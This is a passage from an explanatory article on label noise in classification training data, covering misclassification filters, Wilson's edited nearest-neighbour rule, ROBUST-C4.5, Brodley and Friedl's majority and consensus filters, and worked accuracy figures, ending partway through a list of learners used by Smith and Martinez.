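# Filtering and weighting training examples against label noise, and how the results depend on the learner that detects it

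## Wrong labels, and the idea of removing what a model gets wrong

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data from which a program learns to classify things. In supervised classification, each training example has features, which describe it (the pixels of a photograph, a patient's test results, the words of an email), and a label, which records its class (cat or dog, ill or healthy, spam or not). A learning algorithm, or learner, uses these examples to produce a classifier, a rule that predicts the class of a new case from its features. A decision-tree learner, for instance, produces a branching series of questions in which each path ends in a class. Researchers judge the classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct predictions on cases not used in training.

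Most learners treat every recorded label as correct, and wrong labels usually make the classifier worse. *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014) describes how accuracy falls, learners need more examples to reach the same result, and models grow larger than the problem requires. Wrong labels can also distort simple counts. If 10% of patients have a disease, and the test is wrong for 5% of those with the disease and 5% of those without it, then 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14% of patients will appear to have it.

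A common defence against wrong labels is to train a model on the noisy data, remove the examples whose labels differ from its predictions, and train the final model on the rest. The idea is more than fifty years old and still in use. It helps when the removed labels are wrong, but models also make mistakes on correctly labelled examples, and removing those discards good data. Whether removing examples helps overall depends on the data, the amount of noise and the learner that flags them.

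### Where wrong labels come from

Sometimes the person who assigns a label lacks the information to do it properly. A doctor may not have the result of every test, and a patient may answer the same question differently the second time. Experts also make mistakes, as do the automatic devices that now do some of their work. Non-experts who label data cheaply through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk make more mistakes. In some tasks the classes are a matter of judgement. Specialists who read electrocardiograms, for example, seldom agree on exactly where one part of a heartbeat's trace ends and the next begins. Other errors are clerical, and Frénay and Verleysen cite estimates that about 5% of entries in real-world databases contain encoding errors when nobody takes specific measures against them. They also mention spam filters that learn from users' accidental clicks.

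Newer ways of collecting labels are faster but less reliable. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) lists crowd labelling, web scraping (which uses search engines to assemble a data set from online sources) and weak supervision, in which experts write labelling rules that a program applies to all the data. Each can produce a label that differs from the true class.

### Three kinds of label noise

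Frénay and Verleysen classify label noise by what the probability of an error depends on. The noise is *completely at random* if every example has the same chance p of carrying a wrong label. With several classes, the usual model assumes that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Many papers call this symmetric or uniform noise. In a two-class problem with p = 1/2, the labels carry no information.

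Noise is *class-dependent* when examples of some classes are more likely to be mislabeled than examples of others. This can happen in medical studies that compare patients with healthy controls. Doctors may confirm the disease with a biopsy, which is too invasive to perform on the controls, so the controls get a less accurate test and more of them are mislabeled. A table of probabilities describes such noise completely. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that an example of class i carries the label j.

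The most general kind of noise is *example-dependent*, meaning that the chance of an error also varies with the features. Errors are then more common where classes look alike, or among unusual cases that the expert has rarely seen. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example. It classifies the noise in crowdsourced image labels as class-dependent, because people confuse similar classes.

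Label noise that depends on the example is the hardest kind for any defence that relies on a model's predictions. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat" by accident, a reasonable model will still predict "dog", because most similar photographs are labelled correctly. But if a photograph is ambiguous and annotators tend to get it wrong, the model is likely to be unsure too. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compares class-dependent and example-dependent noise on graph data, where the examples are linked items. Over ten rounds of each, class-dependent corruption spread the errors evenly within each class, while example-dependent corruption repeatedly hit the same examples, and a classifier was more uncertain about those examples. With example-dependent noise, the overall error rate may also be close to zero while most labels in one small region are wrong.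 A model that learns from that region will reproduce the wrong labels, so its predictions will differ from the correct ones.

Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, said it was unclear which kind is most common in practice. More recent work leans towards the example-dependent kind. According to *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), the simpler assumptions often fail because errors depend on the particular example as well as on its class.

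### Added noise and inherent noise

Few real data sets come with a list of their errors, so most experimenters corrupt labels on purpose, which is called *added noise*. SCI2S's *Noisy Data in Data Mining*, a reference page from a research group at the University of Granada, describes the usual procedure. The experimenter copies the data set and changes a chosen percentage of the labels in the copy. The changes may be uniform, replacing a label with a random other class, or pairwise, giving some examples of the largest class the label of the second largest. The experimenter then splits both versions the same way, trains on parts of the corrupted copy, and measures accuracy on parts of the original.

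When experimenters add label noise themselves, they know which labels are wrong, so they can count a defence's *false flags* (correct examples that it marks as mislabelled) and its *missed errors* (mislabelled examples that it leaves unmarked). But the noise may not be realistic. Random flips are probably easier to handle than real errors, for the reason just given, and attempts to imitate example-dependent errors have problems too. One common method gives each example its own probability of a flip and uses randomly drawn vectors to help choose the new class. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) objects that random vectors may not reproduce the mistakes of human experts, and instead uses a model's predictions and uncertainty to decide where to flip labels. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* degrades the images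 themselves, for example by filling the gaps in a handwritten digit with specks until it looks most like a different digit.

The alternative is to test on *inherent noise*, the errors already in the data as collected. These are the errors that matter in practice, but nobody knows where they are, so the experimenter can only train with and without the defence and compare test accuracy. The test labels may also be wrong. Frénay and Verleysen give the example of a spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5%. If 6% of the test labels were wrong, its error rate would appear to be between 5.5% and 6.5%. Inherent noise is also present in the experiments with added noise. SCI2S treat the original data sets as noise-free because their initial noise is unknown, so a result at "0% noise" may come from data with many errors.

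### How a misclassification filter works

After a procedure flags an example as suspect, the experimenter can remove it, lower its weight, or relabel it. The *instance weight* is a number that sets how much an example counts in training, so removal is equivalent to a weight of 0. Relabelling gives the example the class that the model predicts, which corrects a true error but turns every false flag into a new wrong label. Frénay and Verleysen note that in several studies removal worked better than relabelling. They also describe a compromise from work on electrocardiograms, which deletes the doubtful label but keeps the features for a learner that can use unlabelled examples.

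Removal is the oldest remedy and the simplest to follow. A *misclassification filter* removes every training example whose label differs from the prediction of some learner, the *detector*. The standard version uses cross-validation:

1. Split the training set at random into equal parts, say ten.
2. Set one part aside and train the detector on the other nine.
3. Use the resulting classifier to predict the class of every example in the part set aside, and flag each example whose label differs from the prediction.
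4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every part has had its turn.
5. Remove the flagged examples and train the final learner on the rest.

Splitting the data ensures that each prediction comes from a model that never trained on that example. Without it, many learners would memorise the labels, including the wrong ones. In the extreme case, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example would match each example to itself, so it would reproduce every label and flag nothing.

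The detector and the final learner can be different algorithms. When they are the same, the procedure is called a *self-filter*. Some filters use several detectors and remove an example only if enough of them misclassify it.

### A thousand examples

To see what such a filter removes, suppose there are 1,000 training examples from two classes and a detector that predicts the true class 80% of the time, regardless of the recorded label.

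If 5% of the labels are wrong, there are 50 mislabelled and 950 correct examples. The detector predicts the true class for 40 of the 50, and since their labels say otherwise, the filter flags them. It misses the other 10, because there the detector makes the same mistake as the label. On the 950 correct examples the detector errs 20% of the time, which produces 190 false flags. So the filter removes 230 examples, of which only 40, or 17%, had a wrong label. With more noise the picture changes a good deal:

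| Labels that are wrong | Wrong labels removed | Correct examples removed | Share of removals that were wrong | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 0% | 0 of 800 |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 17% | 10 of 770 (1.3%) |
| 30% | 240 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 63% | 60 of 620 (9.7%) |

In general, if a share p of the labels is wrong and the detector's accuracy is a, the share of removed examples that were mislabeled is pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)). This equals one half when p = 1 − a, so the filter removes more mislabeled examples than good ones only if the labels are wrong more often than the detector is. With an 80% accurate detector, more than 20% of the labels would have to be wrong, which is true of very few data sets. The filter still leaves cleaner data at both noise levels in the table. At 5% noise, it cuts the error rate from 5% to 1.3% but removes almost a quarter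 of the training set. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much wrong labels hurt the final learner and how much it needs the lost examples.

The example makes three assumptions that real data violate. First, it has only two classes, so when the detector misclassifies a mislabelled example, it always predicts the wrong label the example already has, and the filter misses it. With more classes, the detector could predict a third label, and the filter would still flag the example. Second, the detector is equally accurate on mislabelled and correctly labelled examples, which example-dependent noise rules out. Third, its accuracy stays at 80% however noisy the data become.

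The table also doesn't show which correct examples the filter removes. Losing the 190 false flags would usually do little harm if they were a random sample of the good data, but a detector errs more on examples near the boundary between classes, in sparsely populated regions, and in small classes. Frénay and Verleysen point out that true exceptions can be hard to distinguish from errors, and that filters are more likely to remove examples of the minority class, which makes an already difficult class harder to learn.

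The assumption of constant accuracy leaves out what Frénay and Verleysen describe as a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". A filter of this kind needs a good classifier, but the classifier can only be trained on the noisy data, which may make it a poor one. Suppose that having 30% wrong labels lowers the detector's accuracy from 80% to 70%. It now flags 210 of the 300 wrong labels and 210 of the 700 correct ones, so half of what it removes is good data, and 90 of the remaining 580 examples are still mislabelled. That is better than 30%, but a much smaller improvement than the table shows. Cross-validation does not solve the problem, because the nine parts used to train the detector are as noisy as the tenth. The evidence on how cautious a filter should be is mixed. Frénay and Verleysen cite work in which removing too many examples lowered accuracy, and other work suggesting that keeping wrong labels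 does more harm than losing too many correct ones.

### From Wilson's neighbours to John's trees

The first filter of this type was instead designed to improve the *nearest-neighbour rule*, which gives a new case the class of the most similar stored example. *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (Wilson, 1972) describes a procedure that checks each stored example against its nearest neighbours, usually three, and deletes the example if most of them belong to another class. The nearest-neighbour rule then uses the remaining examples.

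Wilson's analysis assumes that every stored example is labelled with its true class. Editing still deletes some examples because the classes overlap, so a correctly labelled example of one class can be surrounded by examples of the other. Suppose 80% of the examples in a region belong to class A and 20% to class B. The best possible rule always predicts A and is wrong 20% of the time. The plain nearest-neighbour rule copies the class of the closest example, so it is wrong whenever that example and the new case belong to different classes, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Editing with three neighbours keeps an example only if at least two of its three nearest neighbours share its class. An A example survives with probability 0.896 and a B example with probability 0.104. About 97% of the survivors are A, and the nearest-neighbour rule's error falls to about 22%. Wilson showed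 that, with very many examples, the error after three-neighbour editing is never more than about 15% above the lowest possible error.

So every example deleted here was wrongly flagged as mislabeled. The deletions still help because the final learner reacts strongly to a single stray example. There is no reason to expect the same gain from a learner that already averages over many examples.

In *An Experiment with the Edited Nearest-Neighbor Rule*, Tomek (1976) repeated Wilson's editing until no further examples dropped out. He also tried a stricter version, "all k-NN", which consults the nearest neighbour, then the nearest two, and so on up to k, and deletes an example if any of these votes goes against its class. His simulated data came from two bell-shaped distributions that overlap so much that even the best possible rule would misclassify about a third of cases. On average, results were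 worst with the unedited data, better after one round of editing, better still with unlimited repetition, and best with "all k-NN". Tomek could not prove that repetition works in general. Wilson's proof requires the examples to be independent of one another, and after one round of editing they no longer are, because whether each one survived depended on its neighbours. Tomek also suggested that the edited data would be useful for any type of classifier, but his experiments used only nearest-neighbour rules.

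*Robust Decision Trees* (John, 1995) extended the idea to decision trees. It started from C4.5, a widely used program that grows a tree and then prunes it, replacing a branch with a single answer when the branch exists only to fit a few examples. The pruned tree misclassifies those examples. John argued that if they are useless or harmful at the bottom of the tree, they should not influence the questions at the top. His ROBUST-C4.5 therefore deletes every training example that the pruned tree gets wrong, grows a new tree from the rest, and repeats this until the tree classifies all the remaining examples correctly. It is a self-filter without cross-validation, so only the pruning prevents the tree from memorising its data.

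John compared the two programs on 21 public data sets. Average accuracy rose from 84.42% to 84.88%, but the difference was not statistically significant on most of the data sets. The gain was largest on a small set of Canadian labour negotiations (77.68% to 84.67%). On tic-tac-toe positions, where the labels follow from the rules of the game and contain no errors, accuracy fell from 86.23% to 83.20%. John had predicted such a loss on error-free data that are hard to learn. The trees, however, were 29% smaller on average. On a set of German loan applications, the average tree shrank from about 150 nodes to 31 while accuracy rose by two points.

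Smaller trees are easier for people to read, but they don't show that the filter removed confusing examples, because trees may shrink whenever they are trained on less data. Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, tested whether this explained the smaller trees. On 16 of their 19 data sets, C4.5's accuracy levelled off before it had received all the training data, yet the trees kept growing almost linearly. Randomly cutting the data to the point where accuracy levelled off made the trees 38% smaller on average and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

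Oates and Jensen then turned to ROBUST-C4.5. For each data set they recorded what share of the examples John's program kept, kept the same share at random, and grew an ordinary C4.5 tree. The quantity of interest is

100 × (full tree − tree after random removal) / (full tree − tree after filtering),

where each term is a number of nodes. If the full tree has 100 nodes, the filter brings it down to 70 and random removal brings it down to 87.4, the result is 42%. That is also the figure that Frénay and Verleysen report from the experiment: 42% of the shrinkage came from the smaller data set alone, and the remaining 58% from the choice of examples. Oates and Jensen recommended random removal as the baseline for any method that discards training data. The same baseline matters for accuracy. On most of their data sets a tree lost almost nothing when a large part of its training data disappeared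 at random, so a filter that removes a fifth of the examples and leaves accuracy where it was may have chosen them no better than a lottery would.

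## Land-cover maps from satellites: filters built from three learners

John's filter used one decision tree to choose the training examples for the next. Brodley and Friedl's *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999) used several different learners as detectors and removed an example only when enough of them misclassified it. Their method became the model for most later filters, and their experiments show why it works and when it fails.

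### Labels from three maps that disagree

The idea came from mapmaking. Satellites measure the whole land surface, but a learner needs correctly labeled training sites to turn those measurements into a map of forests, grassland and cropland. Brodley and Friedl had 3,398 sites, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. Each site's features were its latitude and an index of live vegetation for each month of 1987. Its label was one of eleven types of land cover, of which tundra was the most common (735 sites) and broadleaf deciduous forest the least (15).

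The labels came from three older maps, which agreed on only about 20% of the Earth's land surface. The sites lie where the maps agree, but all three can still be wrong. Grassland and wooded grassland are hard to tell apart, especially across a square that size. Some labels record potential vegetation, which is what a region's soil and climate would support, even where people have replaced it. The maps also go out of date in regions that are developing fast.

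Brodley and Friedl added four data sets whose labels also depend on judgement:

- 690 credit card applications, each labelled positive or negative. In a similar application at American Express in Britain, loan officers were right less than half the time about whether borderline applicants would default.
- 2,310 small patches of outdoor photographs, in seven classes such as sky, brick and grass.
- 2,056 patches of photographs of country roads, in nine classes.
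- 3,833 days in north-west Victoria, Australia, with weather measurements and a fire severity from 1 (no fire) to 8.

They then added noise, but only between classes that people are likely to confuse. For the land-cover data, an expert suggested five such pairs, including "grassland" with "wooded grassland" and "bare ground" with "shrubs and bare ground". At a nominal noise level of 20%, each example of a listed class had a 20% chance of receiving its partner's label. This corrupted only 14.2% of the land-cover training labels, because the other classes were left unchanged. Such class-dependent noise is closer to real mistakes than uniform flips are. Within a pair, however, the flips are random, so a typical example of grassland is as likely to be mislabeled as a doubtful one.

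Brodley and Friedl ran each experiment ten times. Each time, they split the data at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, corrupted the training part and filtered it by four-fold cross-validation. They then trained a final learner on the examples that remained and measured its accuracy on the uncorrupted test part.

### One vote, two votes or three

The three detectors, a decision tree, the nearest-neighbour rule and a linear machine, work in very different ways. The linear machine computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and predicts the class with the highest sum, so it can separate classes only with straight boundaries.

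A single-algorithm filter uses one detector, and the single-algorithm filters in Brodley and Friedl's tables are self-filters. Their majority filter removes an example when at least two of the three detectors misclassify it, and their consensus filter removes it only when all three do.

Let f be the chance that a detector misclassifies a correctly labelled example, which produces a false flag. Let u be the chance that, on a mislabelled example, it predicts the same wrong class as the label, so that the error goes unnoticed. If m detectors have the same f and make their mistakes independently, the majority filter produces a false flag when more than half of them err:

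P(false flag, majority) = Σ C(m, j) · fʲ · (1 − f)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than m/2

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j detectors err. For three detectors this is 3f²(1 − f) + f³. The chance of a missed error has the same form with u in place of f. For the consensus filter the two formulas differ:

P(false flag, consensus) = fᵐ

P(missed error, consensus) = 1 − (1 − u)ᵐ

A consensus filter discards a correctly labeled example only if every detector gets it wrong, but it keeps a mislabeled example if even one detector agrees with the wrong label.

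Suppose f and u are both 20%. With three detectors, exactly two err with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%, and all three err with probability 0.8%. The majority filter is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, on good and bad examples alike. The consensus filter wrongly removes only 0.8% of the correct examples but misses 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the wrong labels. Applied to the earlier case of 1,000 examples with 50 wrong labels, the formulas give:

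| Filter | Wrong labels removed | Correct examples removed | Share of removals that were wrong | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 17% | 10 of 770 (1.3%) |
| Majority of three | 45 of 50 | 99 of 950 | 31% | 5 of 856 (0.6%) |
| Consensus of three | 26 of 50 | 8 of 950 | 77% | 24 of 967 (2.5%) |

Under these assumptions, the majority filter makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single detector, as long as each detector errs less than half the time. The consensus filter discards fewer correct labels but misses more wrong ones, and adding detectors increases both effects. With ten independent detectors, it would miss 89% of the wrong labels.

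All of this assumes that the three detectors err independently. If they err on exactly the same examples, both filters perform like a single detector, with 20% false flags and 20% missed errors. Real detectors fall between these two cases. The consensus filter's false-flag rate is then the first detector's rate, f, times the chance that the second errs when the first has, times the chance that the third errs when the first two have.

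### What the filters did to the land-cover data

The table gives each final learner's test accuracy in per cent. Figures in brackets are the shares of training labels that the procedure actually corrupted.

| Final learner | Filter | No added noise | 10% (6.8%) | 20% (14.2%) | 40% (29.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | none | 87.3 | 81.8 | 76.5 | 67.3 |
| | self | 87.0 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 72.5 |
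| | majority | 87.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| | consensus | 87.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 72.9 |
| Linear machine | none | 78.6 | 77.5 | 68.3 | 63.6 |
| | self | 79.1 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 71.0 |
| | majority | 79.5 | 79.7 | 78.6 | 71.8 |
| | consensus | 80.0 | 79.6 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| Decision tree | none | 85.6 | 80.8 | 75.9 | 67.0 |
| | self | 84.7 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 71.9 |
| | majority | 84.7 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
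| | consensus | 85.5 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 71.3 |

At nominal 20% noise, nearest neighbour loses almost 11 points of accuracy without a filter, and the majority filter recovers all but about two of them. The linear machine returns to exactly its noise-free accuracy. At 40% noise, every filter still helps, but even the best leaves each learner 7 to 12 points below its noise-free accuracy.

With no added noise, there was little to gain from filtering. The decision tree's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.7% with either the self-filter or the majority filter, a difference that could be chance. Brodley and Friedl note that they could not tell whether filtering improved true accuracy, since the test labels may be wrong too. They also call their significance tests optimistic, because the ten test sets overlap.

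The counts of removed examples explain much of this. At nominal 20% noise, the majority filter removed about 895 of the 3,063 training sites, of which 357 (40%) had corrupted labels. The consensus filter removed 446, of which 253 (57%) were corrupted. The majority filter therefore removed about 100 more wrong labels, but also about 345 more good sites. It still gave the better nearest-neighbour classifier, by 2.2 points. At 5% noise, the majority filter removed 569 sites, including 101 with wrong labels, and the decision tree hardly improved (83.1% to 83.3%). The consensus filter removed 266 sites, including 92 with wrong labels, and the tree reached 85.8%.

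Some of the sites counted as good in these figures must have had errors of their own, so the shares are probably a little too low. Oates and Jensen recommended random removal of the same number of sites as a baseline. Random removal would leave the proportion of wrong labels unchanged, so it could not explain the gains under added noise.

Judging by the same counts, the three detectors tended to make mistakes on the same sites, although they had different designs. At nominal 5% noise, the nearest-neighbour detector alone flagged 18% of the uncorrupted sites. If the other two had been about as accurate, and their mistakes independent, the majority filter would have flagged about 9% of these sites and the consensus filter about 0.6%. They actually flagged 16% and 6%, and the majority filter was only slightly more precise than a single detector.

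### Credit, photographs and bushfires

The next table covers the other four data sets at nominal 20% noise, using the final learner that Brodley and Friedl plotted. The last two columns give the share of removed examples whose labels the experimenters had corrupted.

| Data set and final learner | No added noise, no filter | 20%, no filter | 20%, majority | 20%, consensus | Corrupted share of removals, majority | Corrupted share of removals, consensus |
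|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, linear machine | 83.5 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 81.5 | 42% | 59% |
| Road photographs, decision tree | 80.0 | 68.2 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 41% | 57% |
| Outdoor scenes, nearest neighbour | 96.2 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 59% | 87% |
| Fire severity, decision tree | 62.0 | 60.1 | 71.4 | 68.1 | 14% | 18% |

The outdoor scenes were the easiest to filter. Colour separates their classes well, so wrong labels stand out, and 87% of the examples the consensus filter removed had corrupted labels. But this data set also showed the clearest loss from filtering when no noise was added. Nearest neighbour's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.6% with the majority filter and to 95.8% with the consensus filter. When a learner is already right 96% of the time, it has few errors to correct, and most of the examples a filter removes are good.

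In the credit data, filtering helped little once noise reached 30%. At 40% noise, the linear machine was 70.7% accurate with the consensus filter and 72.6% accurate with no filter, a gap small enough to be chance. Brodley and Friedl blame the tree and nearest-neighbour detectors, which did worse on these data and, they say, caused the filter to discard many good examples. Their own counts make that doubtful, because the consensus filter discarded 12% of the good examples at this noise level, while the majority filter discarded 40% and gave a better result (74.0%). The consensus filter also missed 76% of the corrupted labels, which seems a more likely cause.

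Filtering gave the largest gains on the road photographs. Foliage makes up 70% of the patches and belongs to four of the confused pairs, so nominal 40% noise corrupted more than half of all training labels. The majority filter raised the tree's accuracy from 59.0% to 77.4%. But the counts of removed examples imply that about 49% of the labels the filter kept were still wrong, against 53% before. Accuracy may have risen anyway because the filter mostly removed isolated labels that the tree would otherwise have grown branches to fit, much as Wilson's editing did for the nearest-neighbour rule, though Brodley and Friedl did not test this.

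On the fire data, the majority filter raised the tree's accuracy from 62.0% to 70.6% even with no added noise, but it did so by deleting nearly every day with a fire. Only 49 of the 972 fire days in the training data remained, and the share of days without fire rose from 72% to 98%. Always predicting "no fire" is right on roughly 70% of days, so the filtered tree had learned to do little else. Brodley and Friedl suspected that the features could not distinguish the severity levels or that the original ratings were too subjective. In either case, the detectors had no basis for judging the labels, and the filter removed about 1,300 days at every noise level, almost the same ones each time.

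Brodley and Friedl concluded from all five data sets that a majority filter is better when training data are plentiful, because keeping wrong labels then does more harm than discarding good examples. The consensus filter is safer when data are scarce.

A filter with more than three learners offers a wider choice of voting thresholds. Moura, Prudêncio and Cavalcanti (2021), in *Label Noise Detection under the Noise at Random Model with Ensemble Filters*, used ten detectors on 20 two-class data sets and varied the number of votes needed to flag an example. When errors were equally common in both classes, about half the votes worked best. When nine out of ten errors fell on the smaller class, the best number depended on how small that class was. On diabetes records with 15% noise, it was eight votes when the classes were equal in size and four when the smaller class made up 20% of the data.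 This is probably because detectors that see few examples of a class rarely predict it, so if most of its members carry the larger class's label, few detectors will vote against that label. Moura and colleagues trained the detectors on data that a consensus filter had already cleaned and added noise only to the examples being checked, an advantage that detectors lack in practice.

### Filtering the data or letting the classifiers vote

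Brodley and Friedl also trained the three learners on unfiltered data and had them vote on new cases directly. On the land-cover task at nominal 20% noise, the vote was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for nearest neighbour alone and 85.0% for nearest neighbour after a majority filter. From 10% noise upwards, one good learner on filtered data beat the vote in every data set except the outdoor scenes. There the vote reached 95.2% at 10% noise, and nearest neighbour on filtered data overtook it only at 20%.

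Filtering the training data and then voting was often better than doing either alone. At 30% noise on the land-cover data, the vote alone scored 75.9%, nearest neighbour after a majority filter 80.2%, and a vote of three classifiers trained on the filtered data 82.0%. But on the original land-cover data, which had little noise, filtering first lowered the vote's score from 87.3% to 86.3% (majority filter) or 87.1% (consensus filter). In a voting ensemble, the other classifiers already outvote one that has fitted a wrong label, so filtering has less effect. Voting also did better in a later, larger comparison on data without added noise.

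### Detectors that make the same mistakes

A group of detectors improves on one only if its members err on different examples, but more variety does not always make a better filter. Sluban and Lavrač (2015), in *Relating Ensemble Diversity and Performance*, tested groups of different learners and found that more varied groups did not make better majority filters and sometimes made worse ones. In consensus filters, variety raised the share of removed examples that were mislabelled, but the less varied groups found more of the wrong labels and had the better overall score.

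The formulas suggest why. A more varied set of detectors often includes a weaker one. If two detectors err 20% of the time and a third errs 40% of the time, all independently, the majority filter's error rate is 16.8%, compared with 10.4% if all three err 20% of the time. With the weaker detector, the consensus filter still wrongly flags only 1.6% of good examples, but it misses 62% of the wrong labels.

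Verbaeten and Van Assche (2003), in *Ensemble Methods for Noise Elimination in Classification Problems*, saw the effect with a single tree learner trained repeatedly on different parts of the data. In one version, each tree omitted a different slice of the training set, so the trees were much alike. The consensus filter removed more examples as the number of trees grew, because near-identical trees agree more easily. In the other version, each tree learned from a random sample drawn with replacement, which made the trees very different. The consensus filter then removed fewer examples as the number of trees grew, since the trees seldom agreed unanimously, and it removed almost no correct examples on the artificial data sets. The paper left open whether filtering beats voting in this setting.

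The measure of success matters too. Sluban and Lavrač counted the wrong labels found. *Using Classifier Diversity to Handle Label Noise* (2015) instead measured how well noise-handling methods performed on 54 data sets, and reported significant gains from choosing a varied set of detectors.

### Errors that every detector learns

Brodley and Friedl use several learners because they also assume that label errors are independent of the particular model fitted to the data. An example that is an outlier for one learner may only reflect that learner's limits, but an example that is an outlier for every kind of model probably has a wrong label.

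Their experiments satisfied this assumption for the noise they added, because they chose the corrupted examples at random within the confused classes. The errors already in the data may not. For both sets of photographs, a program first divided each image into regions by colour, and a person then named the regions. Where foliage and sky blend together, the labelling mistakes follow the colour of the pixels, which the detectors also use as a feature. On the land-cover maps, a label based on potential vegetation can be wrong for a whole farming region at once. Every detector that learns from those sites can learn to call such farmland grassland, in which case no vote among them will flag the error. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) states formally that a vote of models is wrong only where at least half of them share an error, and that class-dependent label noise can create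 such a shared error.

Test data cannot expose systematic label noise if their labels come from the same process. Brodley and Friedl note that high accuracy on such a test set may only show that the learner has fitted the noise well. Someone therefore has to check the sites themselves to find such errors. Friedl later helped to build *GLanCE*, a global set of land-cover training sites (Stanimirova, Tarrio and colleagues, 2023), whose builders combined expert review with a cross-validation filter to remove poorly labelled examples. Most of the evidence for current methods of finding wrong labels in satellite images still comes from tests with added noise. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) reports gains, both in finding the errors and in the final task, on two data sets with 10% to 70% added noise.

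Independence also fails under example-dependent noise, when the labellers and the detectors find the same examples difficult. Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026) imitated such noise in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* by changing the labels of the examples about which a simple linear classifier was least confident. They combined eight varied detectors, with weights that depended on the data set. On average the combination did about as well as a single standard method based on predicted probabilities, but it did better on some data sets and worse on others.

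Brodley and Friedl warn that a detector whose form does not suit the data will systematically flag good examples. They compare this with fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve, where removing the outliers does little to improve the fit. A filter can do more damage. Suppose that patients are ill when their temperature is either too high or too low, and that the detector can set only one threshold. It learns that a high temperature means illness and misclassifies every patient whose temperature is too low, so the filter deletes them. The final learner could have represented both kinds of illness, but it gets no examples of the second. A tree and a nearest-neighbour detector would have outvoted the unsuitable one, which is the best argument for a majority vote among different learners. The vote fails when most of the detectors share the limitation, and it also removes true exceptions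 that no detector can learn.

A recent test on inherent noise may be an example of how results depend on the detector. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, studied 870,514 apps whose labels recorded only whether each app had vanished from the store between two dates. Some developers withdraw their own apps, and some apps that break the store's rules have not yet been caught, so the label is a poor guide to rule-breaking. They ran three different kinds of detector: one that flags apps unusual for their class, one that compares each app with its nearest neighbours, and a linear classifier. In total, 392,954 apps were flagged by at least one detector, but only 7,598 by all three.

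Dobles Montalvan and colleagues found that dropping flagged apps from the training data never improved their final model, a large group of decision trees. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random removed app above a random surviving one. The AUC was 0.7908 without filtering and 0.7899 after they dropped the apps that all three detectors had flagged. The nearest-neighbour detector dropped 162,690 apps, and the AUC fell to 0.7852. The linear detector dropped only slightly more, 185,451, but lowered the AUC about four times as much, to 0.7681. They had chosen a linear detector because one of the same kind as the final model would drop exactly the apps that model finds difficult. But a linear detector also flags apps that follow patterns only the trees can represent, which may be why its filtering did the most harm.

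They also trained a model only on the apps that all three detectors had flagged. Its AUC was 0.25, well below the 0.5 of random guessing, which they took as a sign that the labels in the set are systematically inconsistent. But selecting apps this way could produce that result even if the labels were correct. Two of the detectors flag apps whose labels differ from those expected from similar apps, so a model trained only on such apps will learn the reverse of the usual pattern. The test labels also have the same flaw as the training labels, so a model that had become better at recognising apps that break the rules might not have scored higher.

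## Filtering 54 data sets to which no noise was added

Brodley and Friedl tested their filters on data whose labels they had corrupted on purpose, but someone who has just collected a data set doesn't know how many of its labels are wrong. In *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks*, Smith and Martinez (2013) tested filters in that situation. They left the labels of 54 data sets unchanged and measured whether filtering the training examples improved accuracy on the test examples. Most of the data came from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare learners. The data sets range from fewer than 100 examples (such as one of lung cancer patients) to more than 10,000 (such as one of gamma-ray telescope signals).

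### Nine learners that often disagree

Different learners can make almost the same predictions, so to choose a varied group, Smith and Martinez measured the *classifier output difference* between learners, the probability that two learners predict different classes for the same case. Two learners that are each 80% accurate on a two-class problem have a difference of 0 if they err on the same cases, and 40% if they err on entirely different cases.

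They compared 20 learners from Weka, a widely used collection of learning programs, all with default settings. A clustering procedure joined the two most similar learners into a group, then the next most similar, and so on. Cutting the resulting tree at a difference of 0.18 left nine groups, and they took one learner from each. Their companion paper, *A Comparative Evaluation of Curriculum Learning with Filtering and Boosting* (2013), explains the cut-point: at 0.18 the groups included learners from different families, such as trees and nearest-neighbour methods. A different cut-point would have given more learners or fewer. The nine were:

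- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network
- C4.5, the decision-tree program that John modified
- a random forest, which takes a vote of many decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the data
- 5-nearest-neighbour, which takes a vote of the five most similar examples
- NNge, which merges neighbouring examples of one class into blocks and finds the block closest to the new case
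- locally weighted learning (LWL), which fits a very simple model for each new case and gives similar examples more weight (here the model is a tree with a single question)
- naive Bayes, which estimates how common each feature value is within each class and multiplies the probabilities as if the features were independent
- RIPPER, which builds a list of if-then rules and prunes it
- Ridor, which starts from a default class and adds rules for the exceptions

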